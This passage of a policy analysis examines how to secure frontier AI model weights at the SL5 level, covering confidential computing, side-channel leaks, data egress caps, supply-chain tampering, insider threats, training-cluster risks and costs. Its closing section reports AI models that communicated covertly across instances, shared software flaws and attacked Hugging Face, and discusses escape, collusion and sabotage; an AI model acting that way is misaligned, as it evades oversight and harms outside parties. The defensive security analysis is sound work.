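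IFP therefore suggests testing dangerous models at the small facility. Some tests would be easy to run there, such as asking a model to plan a cyberattack and reading its answer. But testers often need to give a model tools and watch what it does over many hours, which would require installing a simulated network inside the building. Each new simulation would add software to a site that stays safe by changing very little. The agencies might do better to use separate, unconnected machines for testing and government work.

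### Moving weights in an emergency

Of the parts of Recommendation 19, the emergency transfer would help a company most directly. Nevo had suggested using his pilots the same way, to help a company that learns how important its model is only after training it.

Moving the data would be quick. A two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte per second, and a guarded courier could carry the drives. Getting the model to run would take longer because the site would need suitable software and chips with enough memory. The company should therefore provide its software well before any emergency and practice the move with an older model.

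A company could also leave an encrypted copy of the weights at the site and keep the key. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has released an open standard called Weight Custody Manifest that could help with this. According to Help Net Security, a machine must send evidence of its hardware and software to a "key broker" before it can run a model. The broker checks the evidence against conditions set by the model's developer and withholds the key if anything fails to match. This would give the company some protection against a government that wanted to use its model without permission.

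The standard would need changes for an SIDC. A machine without an ordinary network connection can't contact a broker at the company's office, so the broker would have to be inside the building or someone would have to bring the key. The company also couldn't withdraw access remotely unless the key expired after a set time. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real chips, including an Nvidia H100, but the standard is still a developer preview and its public test suite skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. The pilot would be a good place to try the standard with a model whose loss wouldn't matter.

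After the transfer, the company would have to delete every other copy, because a thief could steal any that remained. This could be very expensive if the model already served customers from many data centers, because the company would lose that income. An unreleased model would be much easier to move. Officials would therefore get the most from the refuge if they acted before release, when they might have little evidence of the danger and the company would be eager to start selling.

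The site would be least suited to automating AI research, the work that IFP fears most. A model there could suggest experiments, but another facility would have to run them. If that facility trained a better model, the new weights would be a more attractive target than those at the original site.

The restriction could be useful if the government decided to slow automated research. IFP's idea of pacing includes moving computing power from the riskiest research to running existing models and finding applications for them. An SIDC would let that work continue while keeping the model away from the equipment for training a successor. A government that wanted to secure the research itself would need a different kind of facility, which RAND does not claim anyone can build today.

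## Which technical problems would a program have to solve?

A facility that protected AI research as well as finished models would have to solve six technical problems. AI chips need readable weights to do their calculations, and they give off signals that a spy can record. Useful data has to leave the building. The software is too large for people to check, someone may tamper with the hardware before it arrives, and a trusted employee may work for a foreign state.

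The defenses are at very different stages of development. Engineers could use existing parts to build a cap on outgoing data, but AI chip makers don't yet promise to protect weights from someone who can open the machine.

Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich suggest how to choose among these problems in an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They prioritize weaknesses that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's capabilities to exploit, and involve parts from several suppliers. The last condition matters because a server contains parts from many companies, and each can treat a leak between two parts as another company's responsibility. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich describe three kinds of attack as neglected: reading a machine's emissions, tampering with hardware before installation, and moving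 stolen weights out of a data center.

### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Since a chip can't run a model on encrypted weights, confidential computing keeps the place where they are readable as small as possible. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes an arrangement for a server with an ordinary processor, the host, and a graphics chip that does the AI calculations. In outline, it works like this:

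1. The host sets up a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the server's operating system and administrators cannot read.
2. The two processors establish that they are dealing with genuine, approved hardware and software. The AI chip can prove this by signing a fingerprint of its own software with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The host's protected environment encrypts the weights and sends them across the connection to the AI chip.
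4. The AI chip decrypts them into a region of its own memory that hardware firewalls close to the host's operating system, and starts calculating.

An administrator who takes over the operating system should then find only encrypted data. Irregular, an AI security company that studied the method with Anthropic, considers it promising as one part of a system for securing weights.

The host is the weak point. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, both memory isolation and code checking depend on the host's protected environment. An attacker who broke into that environment could undermine the AI chip's defenses without attacking the chip directly. The owner of the weights therefore has to trust both the AI chip and the host's processor, which are complicated and often come from different makers, even though only the AI chip needs to read the weights.

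In a better design, the weights would reach the host already encrypted for one particular AI chip, and the host would pass them on without being able to decrypt them. The chip must shut the host out of its memory before it decrypts anything, and finish encrypting its results before it lets the host back in. If it got either step wrong for even a fraction of a second, the host could copy whatever was readable.

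This design exists as research. A 2024 architecture called Ascend-CC leaves the host out of the trusted part of the system, and the AI chip's firmware checks that tasks run in the approved order. Ascend-CC shows how the parts could fit together, but it is still a long way from a commercial chip that thousands of servers can use for training.

Physical attacks are a harder problem. Commercial security products for AI chips exclude them from their threat models, which state the attacks each product is meant to stop. A technician with a probe can therefore extract the weights from a chip that fully meets its maker's security claims. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering, but sensors and coatings would have to leave room for cooling, and a false alarm would destroy work.

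To close the first of these two gaps, independence from the host, a program mostly needs a chip maker willing to put a known idea into a product. The other gap, resistance to a skilled attacker with the chip on a workbench, still requires research. Nevo proposes that the National Science Foundation and DARPA fund it. Until that research succeeds, sites will have to rely on keeping people away from the machines, as RAND's inference design does.

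### Signals that leak from the machines

A transistor draws a little current when it switches, so a chip's power use and the electromagnetic field around it depend partly on the data it handles. In a side-channel attack, an attacker can record these signals many times and check which guess about part of a secret best fits the recordings.

An encryption key is the most likely target because it is small, commonly 256 bits. If a machine leaked one bit a minute, an attacker would have the key in a little over four hours, while leaking a two-terabyte model at that rate would take about 30 million years. The size of the weights makes them easier to defend in most other ways, but it does not protect the key.

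A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has an encrypted copy of the weights. The thief might get one from a backup or from a drive in transit, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as an attack vector. A company that shields its computers well but stores encrypted backups carelessly would be relying on the shielding to protect the backups too.

Timing can also leak information. A chip that switches off an idle unit to save power needs a moment to wake it, so another program on the same chip may be able to tell from the delay whether somebody has just used that unit. The designers can keep the unit awake, which uses more electricity, or make every request wait equally long, which reduces speed.

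Governments have been shielding rooms against eavesdropping for decades, and the SL5 Standard uses their rules. Metal barriers weaken the electromagnetic signals that computers emit, and separate power equipment stops an eavesdropper from picking them up through the electricity supply. But an AI data center is hard to shield because its racks need a lot of power and cooling, and every cable or pipe that passes through the barrier could leak signals.

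Thiergart and colleagues' draft specifies 100 decibels of shielding for each rack from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, but they haven't settled whether less would be enough. At 60 decibels, 10,000 times as much signal power would escape, which might still be safe if the building had its own shielding and no stranger could get close. They are also unsure how to separate the power, cooling and fire-suppression equipment that protected areas share.

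Setting the figure well requires measurements of real AI chips, and few such measurements exist. IAPS judges that current AI hardware is poorly defended against side-channel attacks and says that proprietary designs make the hardware hard for independent researchers to study. That difficulty probably helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 differed widely in their views on side-channel attacks. The cheapest useful step might be to give researchers chips, design documents and permission to publish. Nevo's permanent test sites could do this if chip makers cooperated.

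Side channels are also a problem in arms control. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how countries could check compliance with an AI agreement by tapping a data center's network. The taps work only if they intercept all or almost all communication. An egress limit has the same weakness, because it can't slow down data that leaves through radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply.

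### What a cap on outgoing data achieves

An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave each day, slows theft because the weights are so large. An ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer a two-terabyte file in about 4.4 hours. If no more than 10 gigabytes can leave each day, the same transfer takes 200 days.

A cap of ten gigabytes a day is simple to build. It equals just under 1 megabit per second, so engineers can install a link whose hardware cannot transmit any faster. An attacker who controls every computer behind the link still can't change its speed, so the cap is a more dependable defense than software that tries to recognize stolen data.

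A thief could steal the weights faster by compressing them first. RAND tells companies to assume tenfold compression, which would cut the time needed to 20 days. Someone who wants a model for hacking may accept a copy that is slightly worse than the original.

The margin can disappear if the site has to send out a lot of data. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so the cap allows roughly 29,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a team of researchers. But a public service that produced a million tokens a second would need to send about 346 gigabytes a day, and a cap that high would let a thief take the weights within a week. Pictures use up the cap faster, since 10,000 of them at one megabyte each would fill it for the day.

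| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 2 terabytes | Time if compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary link, 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 20 days |
| Five sites, each allowed 10 gigabytes a day | 40 days | 4 days |
| Service producing a million tokens a second | 5.8 days | 14 hours |

These times apply if an attacker uses the whole allowance. Customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving, so the attacker would more likely hide the weights among genuine traffic and take longer.

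If a company runs the same model at several sites, a thief can steal a different piece of the weights from each one and assemble the pieces elsewhere. The company therefore has to set one cap on outgoing data for each model across all its sites, and opening another site means lowering the limit at the others.

A cap also has to cover every route by which data can leave. IAPS distinguishes theft through a data center's main network, through the separate network that staff use to manage the machines, and through covert channels. The management network is attractive to attackers because it reaches every server. Limiting the customer connection to 1 megabit per second would achieve very little if the management network stayed fast.

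Even a complete cap on outgoing data only delays the thief. The delay is valuable if monitoring detects the theft before the copy is complete, or if the company replaces the model so often that the finished copy is out of date. A theft that nobody notices for 200 days still succeeds. This problem needs little invention compared with the other five, but it does require a decision about how much data a service may send and someone willing to refuse exceptions.

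### Billions of lines of code

Much of the risk from software comes from mistakes in how programs handle memory. A program written in C may set aside room for 100 characters and then accept 200. The extra characters overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker can sometimes choose them so that the machine runs the attacker's instructions. In the same situation, Rust normally checks the length and stops the program before anything is overwritten.

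Nevo would build on TRACTOR, DARPA's program for translating C into Rust. TRACTOR has to handle the many C programs that use memory in ways Rust forbids. A translator can mark those passages as "unsafe," which turns off some of Rust's checks, but a program full of such passages gains little from the translation. Rust also can't detect mistakes in a program's logic, so if a company's code wrongly gives interns access to the weights, the Rust version will too.

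Some suppliers deliver their programs only as machine code, without the source code. Nevo therefore also asks for tools that can examine and rewrite machine code, and replace an insecure component while the rest of the program keeps working. These tools would be very useful for the software that comes with AI hardware, which a company can't easily replace with its own.

Formal verification goes further, since a proof can rule out every violation of a specification, but it has taken specialists years of work. *High Voltage*, from Galois, a company that specializes in such proofs, describes an attempt to speed up the work with AI. Galois and its partner Math, Inc. will try to verify about 1,200 lines of Linux code that begin an encrypted connection. RAND's AI security center conceived and funded the trial. A successful proof would show that the code follows its specification and contains no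 memory errors of the kind described above.

The trial uses code that people run, so it is more informative than a demonstration on an example written for the purpose. But it is tiny compared with a billion lines, which is more than 800,000 times as much code and would take a team verifying 1,200 lines every day over 2,000 years. AI may make the work far faster, but somebody would still have to write down what all that code is supposed to do, and nobody knows exactly what that is for much of a research company's software.

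The practical approach is to verify only a few carefully chosen components. The best candidates are the software that controls what leaves the site, the firmware that starts the AI chips and the system that checks signatures on new code. If those parts are sound, mistakes elsewhere do less damage. The SL5 Standard and RAND's inference site both take this approach.

A program could therefore make useful progress without rewriting the industry's software. However, a proof about the software would hold for the machine only if the chip carries out its instructions correctly.

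### Tampering before delivery

An attacker who changes a chip in the factory can bypass every protection that depends on that chip. Smaller parts are easier to tamper with. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into, and IAPS lists power and cooling equipment among the things an adversary might alter. Network cards and switches also run their own software, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that a buyer has to trust all of it.

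Companies already have procedures for securing their hardware supply chains. Under the NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, a company keeps an inventory of its suppliers, passes its security requirements down to their subcontractors, and examines critical parts with X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. These methods are good at finding counterfeits and added components, but a few altered transistors among the billions in a modern chip are much harder to find.

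Inspecting a sample can also miss tampering that affects only a few chips. Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips and an adversary has altered ten of them. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, they have about a 10 percent chance of picking even one of the altered ones. To raise the chance to 97 percent, they would have to examine 3,000, and some of the most thorough tests destroy the chip. Sampling works much better against a flaw that a corrupt designer has put into every chip, as long as the inspectors can recognize it.

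Buying from several suppliers limits the harm that a single corrupt one can do. This is practical for network encryption devices but much less so for AI chips, because a company may have only one supplier that meets its needs.

IAPS wants governments to identify which data center components come from China and move their production to more trusted places. The US Commerce Department could discourage Chinese parts through a rule on information technology imports and the conditions it attaches to export licenses for AI chips. This would reduce the number of factories where China could easily order a change to a component. But an agent could still open a package on its way from a friendly country, so Nevo's plan to track shipping and handling would remain necessary.

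The missing technology is a fast, nondestructive way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design. Until someone develops one, a careful buyer can make tampering expensive and risky for the attacker, but can't be sure it hasn't happened.

### People with access

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Technical defenses have to assume that somebody will be allowed past them.

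Background checks look for signs of trouble in a person's past, so they work best against a planted candidate with a false history and worst against an honest employee whom a foreign service starts to threaten two years later. To catch the threatened employee, companies need to keep monitoring staff after hiring them. Under the SL5 Standard, security, legal and personnel staff share what they know, and the company may suspend someone's access when warning signs appear. Deciding when to do so takes judgment, because debts, foreign relatives and arguments with colleagues are common among people who never betray anyone.

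Screening also becomes less effective as the number of people grows. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 percent chance of working for an adversary. In a group of 50, the chance of at least one such person is about 40 percent. If every operation requires two people, the adversary needs two recruits, and the chance that the group contains at least two falls to about 9 percent. In a group of 500, that chance is 96 percent. The company could still rotate the pairs so that two recruits seldom worked together, but a smaller group would be much safer.

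Nevo proposes a restricted interface to the weights, with a limit on how much data anyone can take out through it. A researcher could ask for a test of the model and receive the results. Someone who had to examine the weights directly would work on an isolated network. Most of the technology for this exists, and the main drawback is inconvenience.

None of these measures protects the research methods that employees remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that keeping those methods from the strongest states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation. A company might persuade a few dozen custodians of the weights to accept these restrictions, but it would have much more trouble persuading a whole research department. Employees who found the rules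 intolerable could take their knowledge to a competitor.

### Why training is harder to protect

A site that only runs a finished model can have a small staff, software that rarely changes and weights that never change. Training has none of these advantages, and each difference weakens several of the defenses.

Researchers need to see what is happening as they compare versions of a model, look for the cause of a failure and try another approach, often several times a day. If 200 researchers each submitted three code changes a day and each reviewer could check 20, the company would need 30 full-time reviewers. By comparison, an inference site might have to check new code only a few times a year. A foreign intelligence service could also try to recruit any of the 200 researchers.

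Tampering with a model's weights is harder to detect during training than afterward. Once the model is finished, staff can check the weights every day by calculating a fingerprint, a short number that changes if the file is altered. During training, the weights change at every step, so a new fingerprint isn't evidence of tampering. An attacker could make a small alteration that looked like part of the process, and the company would have to notice its effect on the model's behavior. It might not, especially if the attacker designed the change to stay hidden until a particular situation arose.

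Training also produces **checkpoints**, saved versions of the model that let a company resume after a breakdown. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that each one is a portable copy of the model, and that existing standards don't adequately cover how to protect them. If a company saved a two-terabyte checkpoint every three hours, it would write 16 terabytes a day, or 1,600 times what a cap of 10 gigabytes a day would let out. The company therefore has to keep checkpoint storage inside the protected area and guard it as closely as the chips.

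The **traffic between machines** is the most distinctive difficulty. Thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results. If a chip sent its neighbors one terabyte per second, it would send as much data as a two-terabyte model contains every two seconds. The foundation says that AI networks lack the points where ordinary security equipment could inspect this traffic. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports that the security company Lava Labs found these networks were often unencrypted, poorly monitored and highly privileged. An intruder who gets into one machine may therefore easily reach the rest.

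The SL5 Standard requires encrypted connections, which would prevent both attackers and monitoring devices from reading the data on a cable. The chips themselves would then have to report suspicious activity, which makes their security even more important.

A large inference service also runs on many connected chips, so it shares some of these problems. But engineers can divide those chips into small groups that each run a copy of the model and need to exchange little data with one another, whereas a training run normally has to work as a single system.

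An attack is hard to handle even after it is detected. Suppose a training cluster has 100,000 chips and each costs $2 an hour to use. Stopping for one day to investigate an alarm would waste $4.8 million of computing time, and the alarm might be false. Managers would therefore be under pressure to keep training. They would also have to decide which earlier checkpoint to restart from, because every checkpoint saved since the intrusion might be corrupt.

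Some newer training methods may be easier to protect. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Much of the computing goes into making the attempts, which is inference. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites isolated from one another could do this work for a day at a time, then exchange the results on encrypted drives. Nobody knows how much slower the model would learn, but a program could find out with an inexpensive experiment on a small model whose weights didn't need protection.

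### Two research managers at DARPA

IAPS argues that technology for defending against the strongest states lacks funding. It proposes that the Defense Department direct DARPA to create two program manager positions, one for AI hardware security and one for the physical supply chain. The request is modest but could have large effects, because a DARPA program manager defines a problem, recruits research teams and decides which teams keep their funding.

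The hardware manager could handle physical attacks and emissions together, because an attacker can still extract secrets from a chip that resists only one of them. The supply-chain manager could look for ways to compare a finished chip with its design. IAPS also lists preventing the theft of weights as a research priority, but neither manager's title clearly covers it. Someone would have to assign it, or both programs could overlook it, as happens with security problems that no single supplier is responsible for.

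IAPS also suggests funding work through small-business grants, flexible contracts and prizes. A prize would suit a problem with a clear test, such as extracting a key from a shielded machine within 30 days. It would be less suitable for developing new methods of chip inspection, because a team may need several years and expensive equipment before it has results.

Researchers also need to know which attacks companies face, or the program might spend years on a defense against an attack nobody is using. Most AI companies have no duty to report a breach, and OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant one in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. IAPS wants companies to share information about incidents and near misses with government. It suggests doing this through a planned federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure, a voluntary arrangement, or conditions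 in government contracts.

IAPS also observes that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. This applies most strongly to shielding and chips. Operators can start limiting egress, giving fewer people access and controlling checkpoints better in existing buildings, and these measures would be worth having even if the research took longer than expected.

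In the table, "research" means finding a workable method where none is known yet, "engineering" means adapting a known method to AI systems, and "adoption" means using something that already exists.

| Problem | Research | Engineering | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Nevo and IAPS: more resistant hardware | Thiergart and colleagues: chips that don't rely on the host | RAND: existing chips inside an isolated site |
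| Emissions | Nevo and IAPS: defenses against side-channel attacks | Nevo: government technology in commercial products | Thiergart and colleagues: government rules for shielded rooms |
| Outgoing data | IAPS: ways to prevent the theft of weights | Thiergart and colleagues: hardware caps; Nevo: restricted interfaces | RAND: data diodes |
| Large codebases | Nevo: automatic rewriting and easier verification | RAND: small, formally verified parts | Thiergart and colleagues: only tested and signed code near the weights |
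| Hardware tampering | IAPS: supply-chain security | Nevo: tracking of components from factory to use | Thiergart and colleagues: NIST guidance; IAPS: more trusted suppliers |
| Insiders | None proposed | Nevo: systems that limit and monitor access | Thiergart and colleagues: private vetting and two-person rules; RAND: restricted physical access |
| Training | Thiergart and colleagues: detection of poisoned data, training across separate sites | Thiergart and colleagues: isolated enclaves and encrypted links between chips | Foundation for American Innovation: strict access controls for checkpoints |

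## What would it cost, and what would the money buy?

The published estimates for SL5 run from $37 million to tens of billions of dollars. They differ because they cover different buildings, from a small site that demonstrates how to run a model securely to government data centers large enough for the most advanced AI. Nobody has published an estimate of the total cost. The missing costs include the research program, staff screening and the slower work that SL5 would impose on AI companies, which could cost more than some of the buildings.

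### What the published estimates cover

The first two estimates in the table, which the Institute for Progress takes from RAND, are for two sizes of RAND's secure inference data center. The third is Nevo's "tens of billions," which could mean anywhere from $20 billion to $90 billion.

| Facility | Estimate | What it would do | What the estimate does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept (RAND) | $37–50 million | Show that the inference design works | Any training of models |
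| Enterprise-scale site (RAND) | $277–345 million | Run finished models for regular use | Any training of models |
| Full-scale facilities (Nevo) | "Tens of billions" | Probably train models as well as run them | The rest of the sprint, including pilots, research and screening |

The price of AI hardware limits how big RAND's sites could be. According to the Institute for Progress, a rack-scale system, a cabinet of AI chips that work together as one machine, can cost more than $3 million. At that price, $50 million would buy at most 16 racks and $345 million at most 115, before paying for walls, guards and data diodes. If RAND's totals include the chips, the sites would hold fewer racks than that. Sites of that size could serve government analysts but not the customers of a large AI company.

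Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars looks less extreme next to the cost of ordinary AI data centers. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* describes a study by the research group Epoch AI that found a leading data center could soon cost as much as $200 billion. Much of the money in Nevo's estimate would probably buy chips, power equipment and buildings that somebody would have needed anyway.

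Nevo doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of computing. It would help to know the security premium, which is the difference in price between an SL5 site and an ordinary one with the same computing power. If the ordinary site cost $20 billion and the SL5 site cost $24 billion, the country would be paying $4 billion for security and $20 billion for computing it could use. The premium is probably a larger share of the total at small sites, because a formally verified controller costs about the same to develop whether it protects ten racks or a thousand.

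The hardware would also age quickly. Epoch AI found that performance per chip grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year and that the performance of AI supercomputers doubles every nine months, ITPro reports. RAND envisions its inference site operating for five years. If both trends continued that long, new chips would be about ten times as fast as the site's, and new supercomputers would be about 100 times as powerful as those from the year it opened. The old site could still protect its models, but it might be too small to run the latest ones. A government that wanted to keep a full-scale site near the frontier would have to pay to replace much of the hardware.

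### Costs that nobody has estimated

**Slower research** may be the largest of these. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest protections for research methods to change how whole organizations operate, but they don't quantify the effect. Protecting weights alone should be less disruptive, though Thiergart and colleagues' rules on code and access would still slow researchers down.

A company that spends $20 billion a year on research and gets 10 percent less out of it loses $2 billion a year, almost six times the price of RAND's larger site. The lost time could matter even more. If all the leading American companies worked 10 percent more slowly and their Chinese rivals did not, the Americans would lose about 1.2 months of progress each year. The Institute for Progress estimates the American lead at about eight months. A government that cared only about keeping that lead should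 accept the slowdown if the chance of a theft that erased it was above 15 percent a year and SL5 would prevent the theft. If research slowed by 30 percent, the threshold would rise to 45 percent. The case for SL5 therefore depends heavily on how much it would slow research, which nobody has measured.

**Staff** would be a continuing expense. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorized people to be present in a protected area at all times. That takes at least nine employees working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for illness and holidays. The standard also calls for a response to an alarm within 15 minutes if sensitive material is in locked containers, and within five if it is not, which probably means keeping guards on site. A company would need these teams at each location, as well as investigators to vet staff and lawyers to determine what the investigators may ask. It might also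 have to pay more to keep engineers who could work for a competitor without these security measures.

Construction delays can cost more than the construction itself. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a think tank study of where to build AI data centers, estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US site a year late would cost more than $500 million over the site's life, or over 5 percent of its total value. That is more than the entire cost of RAND's enterprise-scale facility. If shielding and extra inspections delayed such a site by three months, the loss would be about $125 million, assuming it is proportional to the length of the delay.

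The Carnegie estimate is for a site that hasn't opened. Retrofitting an existing one could cost more because the owner might have to switch off machines that are already earning money. US data center operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024, according to IAPS. The longer they build without this protection, the more sites they may later have to convert or replace.

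**The research program** has no budget either. For comparison, the Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year for all its duties, only a few of which concern SL5. Developing AI chips that resist physical attack would need separate funding.

Adding a backup site in case an attack shut down the first would raise the cost. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes interrupted the power supply, and the buildings' fire suppression systems then caused water damage. At RAND's prices, two enterprise-scale sites in different regions would cost between $554 million and $690 million.

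### Who should pay?

All three published estimates look small compared with the biggest technology companies' capital spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. RAND's highest figure, $345 million, is about 0.05 percent of that, and $20 billion is about 3 percent. Even $90 billion, near the top of what "tens of billions" could mean, would be about 12 percent, and builders would spread it over several years.

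These percentages show that the industry could afford the buildings, but not who should pay for them. The four companies expect to earn back the $725 billion, whereas much of the benefit of SL5 would go to the rest of the country. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the weights most worth stealing, aren't among the four.

The sums also look much larger beside public spending. A $20 billion program would be more than four times the $4.6 billion that Nevo cites for AI-related federal contracts in August 2023. The proof of concept, though, would cost only about half of what the Institute for Progress wants CAISI to receive each year.

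Companies could pay what an ordinary data center would cost and the government could pay the extra cost of security, since the public gets most of the extra protection. The objection is that a company creates the danger by building a model worth stealing. Owners of American nuclear power plants pay for their own guards, and AI companies could also pay for their own security. That seems fair if every leading company has to do so.

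Whether the government paid for the security or required it, somebody would need to know how much it adds to construction costs. Otherwise, a company could label ordinary construction as security and ask the government to pay, or officials could impose a rule without knowing what it would cost.

### What a rival could get without the weights

Even if SL5 worked perfectly, a rival would have other ways to catch up. One is to steal research methods, or algorithmic insights, which RAND covered in a separate report in July 2026. Some of these insights improve training, while others make a finished base model more useful or cheaper to run.

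Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival who stole eight months' worth of average progress could therefore get the same results with half the computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. At the historical rate, China would need about 27 months' worth of methods to make up the difference, though a single breakthrough can be worth far more than the average advance.

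Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, but newer models will overtake it. A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds from then on, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A thief who had stolen this technique before its inventors published it could have made each of their own language models much more useful.

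The Chinese company DeepSeek shows that good methods can reduce the computing power needed to train a model, but don't remove the need for expensive hardware. Public reports suggest that its models matched leading American ones on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget, partly because of new methods. DeepSeek put the computing cost of one model's final training run at $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

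An egress limit that would delay weight theft for months does almost nothing to protect an idea that fits in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design modern language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. RAND consulted 20 experts for its report, and those at the workshop were most worried about intelligence gathered from people, including employees who talk too much.

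The report lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from RAND's 2024 work on weights, but six are new:

- drawing information out of someone in conversation;
- learning from former employees;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- watching or listening from outside the workplace;
- doing the same from inside it;
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows.

Some of the 44 don't require a state's resources. The experts thought that even a lone amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a talkative former employee. An AI coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase may also show employees things the company meant to keep from them.

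Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, matched to the same five categories of attacker as the levels for weights. The first two consist mostly of good ordinary practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a program to detect insiders, and the top two require isolated sites and personal restrictions that would be very hard to impose on a research department. These levels build on the protection of weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A company's spending on weight security therefore helps protect its insights too, but isn't enough by itself.

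A company could protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at the second level if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights. This choice would also affect the cost of its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues apply different parts of the US intelligence agencies' construction rules depending on whether a company wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or to stop sabotage and the theft of algorithms as well.

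Protecting every insight at the highest level would probably be a mistake. Some methods give their inventors an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else discovers them, and publishing other methods can help medicine or basic science. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let companies decide which insights are worth protecting. It makes sense to protect methods that are hard to rediscover and would remain valuable for years, as long as the company can recognize them early enough.

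In **distillation**, a rival sends a model many questions through its public service and trains another model to imitate the answers, so it doesn't need to break in. According to the Institute for Progress, this lets Chinese companies avoid much of the expensive reinforcement learning behind the best American models. The institute cites a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. That estimate deserves some caution because American AI companies have an interest in government action against distillation, but even half of seven months would be a large gain on a lead of eight months.

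SL5 wouldn't prevent distillation from a model that serves the public, because customers have to receive its answers. The Institute for Progress proposes countering distillation with common industry safeguards and legal protection for companies that warn one another about suspicious customers. Those customers might otherwise accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law. It also recommends stricter controls on chips, since companies with fewer chips have to train smaller models, which learn less from a large one. The warnings and safeguards would cost very little compared with a secure data center. They are probably the better place to start if the only goal is a longer lead over rivals in models that those rivals can already query.

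A rival could also wait for models of similar capability to become available. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models and **open-weight models** (those whose weights anyone can download) trail the frontier by around eight months. It expects Chinese organizations to be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026. These organizations can make progress without stolen weights. The White House has asserted, for example, that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which the institute considers the best current Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

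At the current pace, protecting the weights of a single model preserves a lead of about eight months. That could be enough time to repair important software before an attacker gets an equally capable model. The benefit recurs with each new American model, since a thief who could take every one would never fall eight months behind. Protection would also preserve a longer lead if other policies succeed. The Institute for Progress thinks that stricter chip controls and measures against distillation might extend the lead to more than two years, which a single theft could wipe out.

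### When a model can do the research

The case for SL5 is much stronger if the model can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company nearing that point as a primary use case for their standard. They argue that a growing share of a frontier model's economic value then comes from the company's own research rather than from customers. One sign of this shift is that leading AI companies already use more computing power to develop new models than to serve existing ones, according to the Institute for Progress.

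The other ways of catching up would then be less useful to a rival. If the company kept its research model to itself, outsiders couldn't collect its answers for distillation. Open-weight models might still be eight months behind, but if research had sped up, eight months would mean much more progress. A thief could also use the stolen model to look for new methods, including some that the American company had kept secret.

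Automation might even make algorithmic insights easier to protect. If AI systems did most of the research on an isolated network, fewer people would need to understand the newest methods, so a foreign intelligence service would have fewer people to recruit. This is speculative, and the people who reviewed the results would still know some of the most important ideas.

The thief would need chips to take full advantage of the model. A Chinese developer with a tenth of the computing power of the company it stole from could run far fewer copies and test far fewer ideas. The theft would help the developer catch up but might not let it overtake the company. Having fewer chips limits the damage, but there is still a reason for SL5, because the developer would be much further behind without the stolen model.

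This makes the price comparison less encouraging, because RAND's inexpensive sites do no training. They can protect a model that analyzes secret documents, but protecting automated research, the benefit that best justifies SL5, would need something closer to the full-scale facilities that Nevo expects to cost tens of billions.

### Keeping the model inside

SL5 could also prevent a model from escaping on its own. According to the Institute for Progress, before the OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, separate instances had found ways to communicate during training and internal tests and had shared flaws they found in common software. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked its models' behavior and found three similar attacks.

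An isolated network with a hardware limit on outgoing data would have made it much harder for the OpenAI models to reach anyone outside. Thiergart and colleagues say the defenses against foreign states and against misbehaving models overlap substantially, so much of the same money would pay for both. But their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for misbehaving models. Isolating a building also doesn't stop copies of a model inside it from cooperating with each other, sabotaging research or misleading the staff.

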